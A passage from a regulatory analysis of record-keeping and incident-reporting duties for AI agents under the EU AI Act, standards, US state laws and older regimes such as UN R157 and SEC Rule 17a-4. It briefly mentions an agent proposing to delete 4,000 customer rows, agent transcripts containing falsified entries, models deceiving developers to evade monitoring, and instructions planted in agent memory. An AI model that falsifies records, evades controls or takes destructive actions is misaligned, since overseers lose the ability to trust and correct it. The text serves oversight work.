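The EU AI Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

For every other system, the company must work out the fields itself. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends deriving them from the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. Article 12 doesn't mention proposed actions, verdicts, rule versions or replacement actions. So if the database agent were high-risk, its operator might argue that an entry reading "4,000 rows moved to quarantine" satisfied the article.

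The first purpose is the best argument against that reading. An attempt to delete 4,000 customer rows is a clear sign of risk, and a log of only executed actions would omit it. The same purpose supports logging versions, because a provider cannot identify a substantial modification without knowing what changed. No court has yet had to decide whether Article 12 requires this much.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those logs can miss. The argument is persuasive about what investigators need but less so about what the law requires, because Article 12 explicitly requires the names of human reviewers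 only for biometric systems. This suggests that lawmakers did not intend to require them everywhere.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

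Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If a deployer runs the harness and a provider runs the model, neither has to collect the other's records. If the agent changes an outside database, the database's owner may have no duty under either article. Once six months have passed since an intervention, each party could lawfully delete its part of the trace at a different time.

Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but the minimum for logs is six months. An investigator in the fifth year might therefore find a full description of the system but no record of its decisions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the six months could end before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps.

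### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
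- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused, or probably caused, the incident. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) gives the deadline as 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

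These limits make it important to record when someone became aware of an incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, so both should log when they learned of it and when they passed it on. They also need evidence of the cause in time to use it. The July 2026 investigation showed that estimating when actions took place and tracing messages to their authors can take much longer than two days.

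Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident also may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The database team changed its rule the day after the deletion. After a serious incident, a team should save runnable copies of the agent and the rule set before changing either, and record whom it informed and when.

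Article 73 requires a report only when harm occurs, which is its main limitation for a control runtime. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent falls outside the article unless the compromise leads to one of the listed harms. If a runtime blocks a dangerous action in time, there is usually nothing to report. Regulators may therefore never see successful interventions, even though these can give early warning of a serious incident.

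### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most agents. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. That date still applies to everything the Omnibus did not postpone, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

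Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, through an interface or with access to source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. These powers cover any relevant records that exist but don't require a provider to log each tool call, so a request for an agent's proposed actions could produce nothing if the provider never stored them.

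Pustozerova and colleagues explain that, under the new Article 75(1a), companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. This could help investigators by putting evidence about the agent and its model in one place.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about what an incident report should contain. Under Commitment 9, the report covers the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. The analysis includes the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Signatories agree to submit a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach and to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years.

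A root cause analysis depends on the quality of the records available. Ezell and colleagues criticized a draft of the code because the EU had not explained how companies should carry out this analysis or what information they should use. The final version lists more of that information but doesn't define fields for individual decisions, so a signatory would still have to decide in advance to record which rule failed and in which version.

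### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European logging standard

Two technical standards could fill some of the gaps in Article 12. One, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by early June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives the number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

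*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the earlier draft. It divides the triggers for logging into routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The logs should contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. For an error, they should also contain its severity, the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, any escalation and the recovery steps. An annex provides a sample data structure, but the draft does not require a particular one.

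An operator could record an escalation as human oversight and a blocked call as a failed operation. Decision 2071 is harder to classify because the runtime worked as intended when it ran a quarantine instead of the proposed deletion. The "fallback" field could hold the quarantine, but an operator would still need to add the deletion's arguments and the version of the rules.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May 2026 draft that Europe's standards bodies circulated for comment. It follows Article 12 closely, with separate clauses on events that may indicate a risk, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help providers and deployers monitor a system. It also covers storage, protection and privacy, and has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. That clause could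 be particularly useful for agents, since a new tool can allow kinds of action that nobody thought to log before.

The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements. Smith describes this as a deliberate division of work, in which the international standard provides the technical basis and the European one connects it to the AI Act. If enough national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a final vote. They would then address the comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A gap that a reviewer finds now could therefore remain in the first published standard.

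A published standard gains special legal effect only if the European Commission reviews it, is satisfied with it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies can also comply in other ways. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft is more specific about fields than either summary, but following it would not give a company that presumption.

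### State laws in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of very large AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, so a developer could complete it without any decision records.

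Deciding whether an incident qualifies can require much more evidence. Most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. To apply it, a developer would need to know what the model did, what the controls recorded, and what the test's designers intended. The model's own transcript might not be enough, because it can contain falsified entries, as the July 2026 transcripts did.

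New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline: developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A developer whose logs were as hard to find as those of Brandy Wityak's clients could reach the deadline without having learned anything about the incident. Like California's law, the RAISE Act does not require developers to log an agent's individual actions.

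Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits as well as incident reporting, and audits generally require a broader range of records. A developer can write an incident report from the records of one failure, but an auditor checking whether a control works consistently also needs records of ordinary cases, including actions the runtime allowed. Any audit export should also include the query used to select the records and a list of known gaps.

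California's law has one exact retention rule. Developers may redact trade secrets and certain other information from the safety documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule preserves a company's description of its safeguards but doesn't require it to keep records of what those safeguards did.

### Records of automated driving

Older rules in other fields are much more exact. UN Regulation 157, which countries use to approve cars with automated lane keeping, requires each car to have a data storage system for automated driving. These cars can steer and control their speed on certain roads, but may prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually slowing to a stop.

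The storage system records a defined list of events, several of which resemble events in an agent's run.

| What the car records | Closest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Activation of the automated system | The start of a run |
| Deactivation, including by the driver's steering, braking or acceleration | A person taking over or overriding the agent |
| A request for the driver to take over, with the reason | An escalation to a person, with the rule that caused it |
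| Reduction or suppression of the driver's input | A replacement or limited action |
| A minimum risk manoeuvre | A safe fallback, or a stop |
| The software version at the time of the event | The versions of the model and the rule set |

Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second. If several entries have the same time, the record must still show their order. Investigators must be able to read the data through a standard interface, even after a serious crash. Manufacturers must protect the data from manipulation. The system may overwrite only its oldest entries when it runs out of space.

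The rule can be this precise because it focuses on whether the car or the driver was in control. It doesn't require enough data to explain why the car acted as it did. An entry may show that the system reduced the driver's input without showing what the driver tried to do. A runtime that copied this list exactly would likewise record that it intervened in decision 2071 but not the proposed deletion. The better features to copy are the mandatory reason, the software version in every record, and the requirement that the data survive a crash.

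### The audit-trail option in SEC Rule 17a-4

Regulation 157 specifies which events to record. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission specifies how securities brokers must preserve records that other rules already require. For many years, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022, the commission added an alternative. Brokers may now use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail containing:

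- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it
- the identity of the person responsible, if applicable
- any other information needed to establish that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

Hashes alone would not meet the last requirement, because the broker must be able to recreate the original. A decision record that the runtime fills in after an action could satisfy the rule if the storage also kept the earlier version.

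Brokers must keep many records for three years and some for six, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two years. Brokers must also be able to supply each record and its audit trail in both human-readable and usable electronic formats. The rule applies to an agent's records only if they belong to a category that brokers must keep, such as business communications. It is still a good model for other operators, although, like hashes and signatures, it does not protect against false entries.

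### What incident reports for agents omit

Public databases of AI incidents contain less information than either of these older regimes requires. Ezell and colleagues note that the databases rely on voluntary and largely public information, and usually exclude material such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. So readers can often learn what harm occurred but not what led to it.

Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements that a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain, which two editors compiled from the contributions of 23 experts. They found no existing standard for reporting security incidents involving agents. Their list puts more emphasis than Ezell and colleagues' framework on delegation, trust boundaries, messages between agents, and reads from and writes to the agent's memory. An attacker might plant an instruction in that memory weeks before it causes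 harm, and a report that began with the harmful action would then miss the cause.

The list distinguishes the tools available to an agent from those it used, the planned arrangement of agents from the one that ran, and the autonomy the design allowed from the autonomy the agent exercised. For example, a system might require a person to approve every deployment, while in practice one reviewer approves everything within seconds. A report on the design alone would make the oversight look stronger than it was.

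However, the list omits parts of an intervention, including the runtime's verdict, the version of its rules, and any replacement action. Its entry on tool use covers "exact tools invoked, arguments passed, responses received". For decision 2071, a report could correctly list the quarantine there and omit the proposed deletion, because the deletion tool never ran. The proposal might appear only in the agent's messages or reasoning. Operators who use the list should add separate fields for proposed and executed calls.

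It also asks for authentication tokens, which could give a reader access to live systems. A hash of each token would usually be enough to match records. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might even cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company should store from the part it should report, and suggest that standardized reports use broad categories instead of free text.

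The paper's 17-element scheme is a preliminary summary of expert opinion, and contributors did not necessarily endorse every part. The paper doesn't test whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from those elements, and it leaves open which of them should be mandatory. It is most useful for identifying facts that existing reports have no place for.

### From duties to record fields

The table shows what laws and standards require as of October 2026. Where a text specifies purposes instead of fields, the last column lists the fields an operator would need for those purposes.

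| Duty or proposal | Status | Record fields |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None named for most systems; proposed action, verdict, outcome, and model and rule versions |
| AI Act, Article 12, remote biometric identification | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 | Start and end of use, reference database, matched input, human reviewers |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Law; same dates as Article 12 | No extra fields; logs kept for at least six months |
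| AI Act, Article 73 | Law since 2 August 2026, with little clear application before December 2027 | Time of awareness, harm, evidence of cause, preserved versions, notices sent |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law since 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents and corrective measures |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Voluntary | Chain of events, inputs, outputs, failed safeguards; kept for at least five years |
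| ISO/IEC 24970 | Standard; European version listed as a final draft | Time, component, error, fallback, escalation, recovery |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Events grouped by the purposes in Article 12 |
| California SB 53 | Law since 1 January 2026 | Date of incident and of discovery, reasons it qualifies, description, internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Time of determination, and the evidence behind it |
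| UN Regulation 157 | Law where countries apply it, for approved vehicles | Event, reason, date and time, software version |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | Law for US securities brokers, who may use write-once storage instead | Every change, its time, the person responsible, and the original record |
| Pustozerova and colleagues' list | Voluntary proposal | Messages, reasoning, memory, tools, autonomy, identity, delegation, communication between agents |
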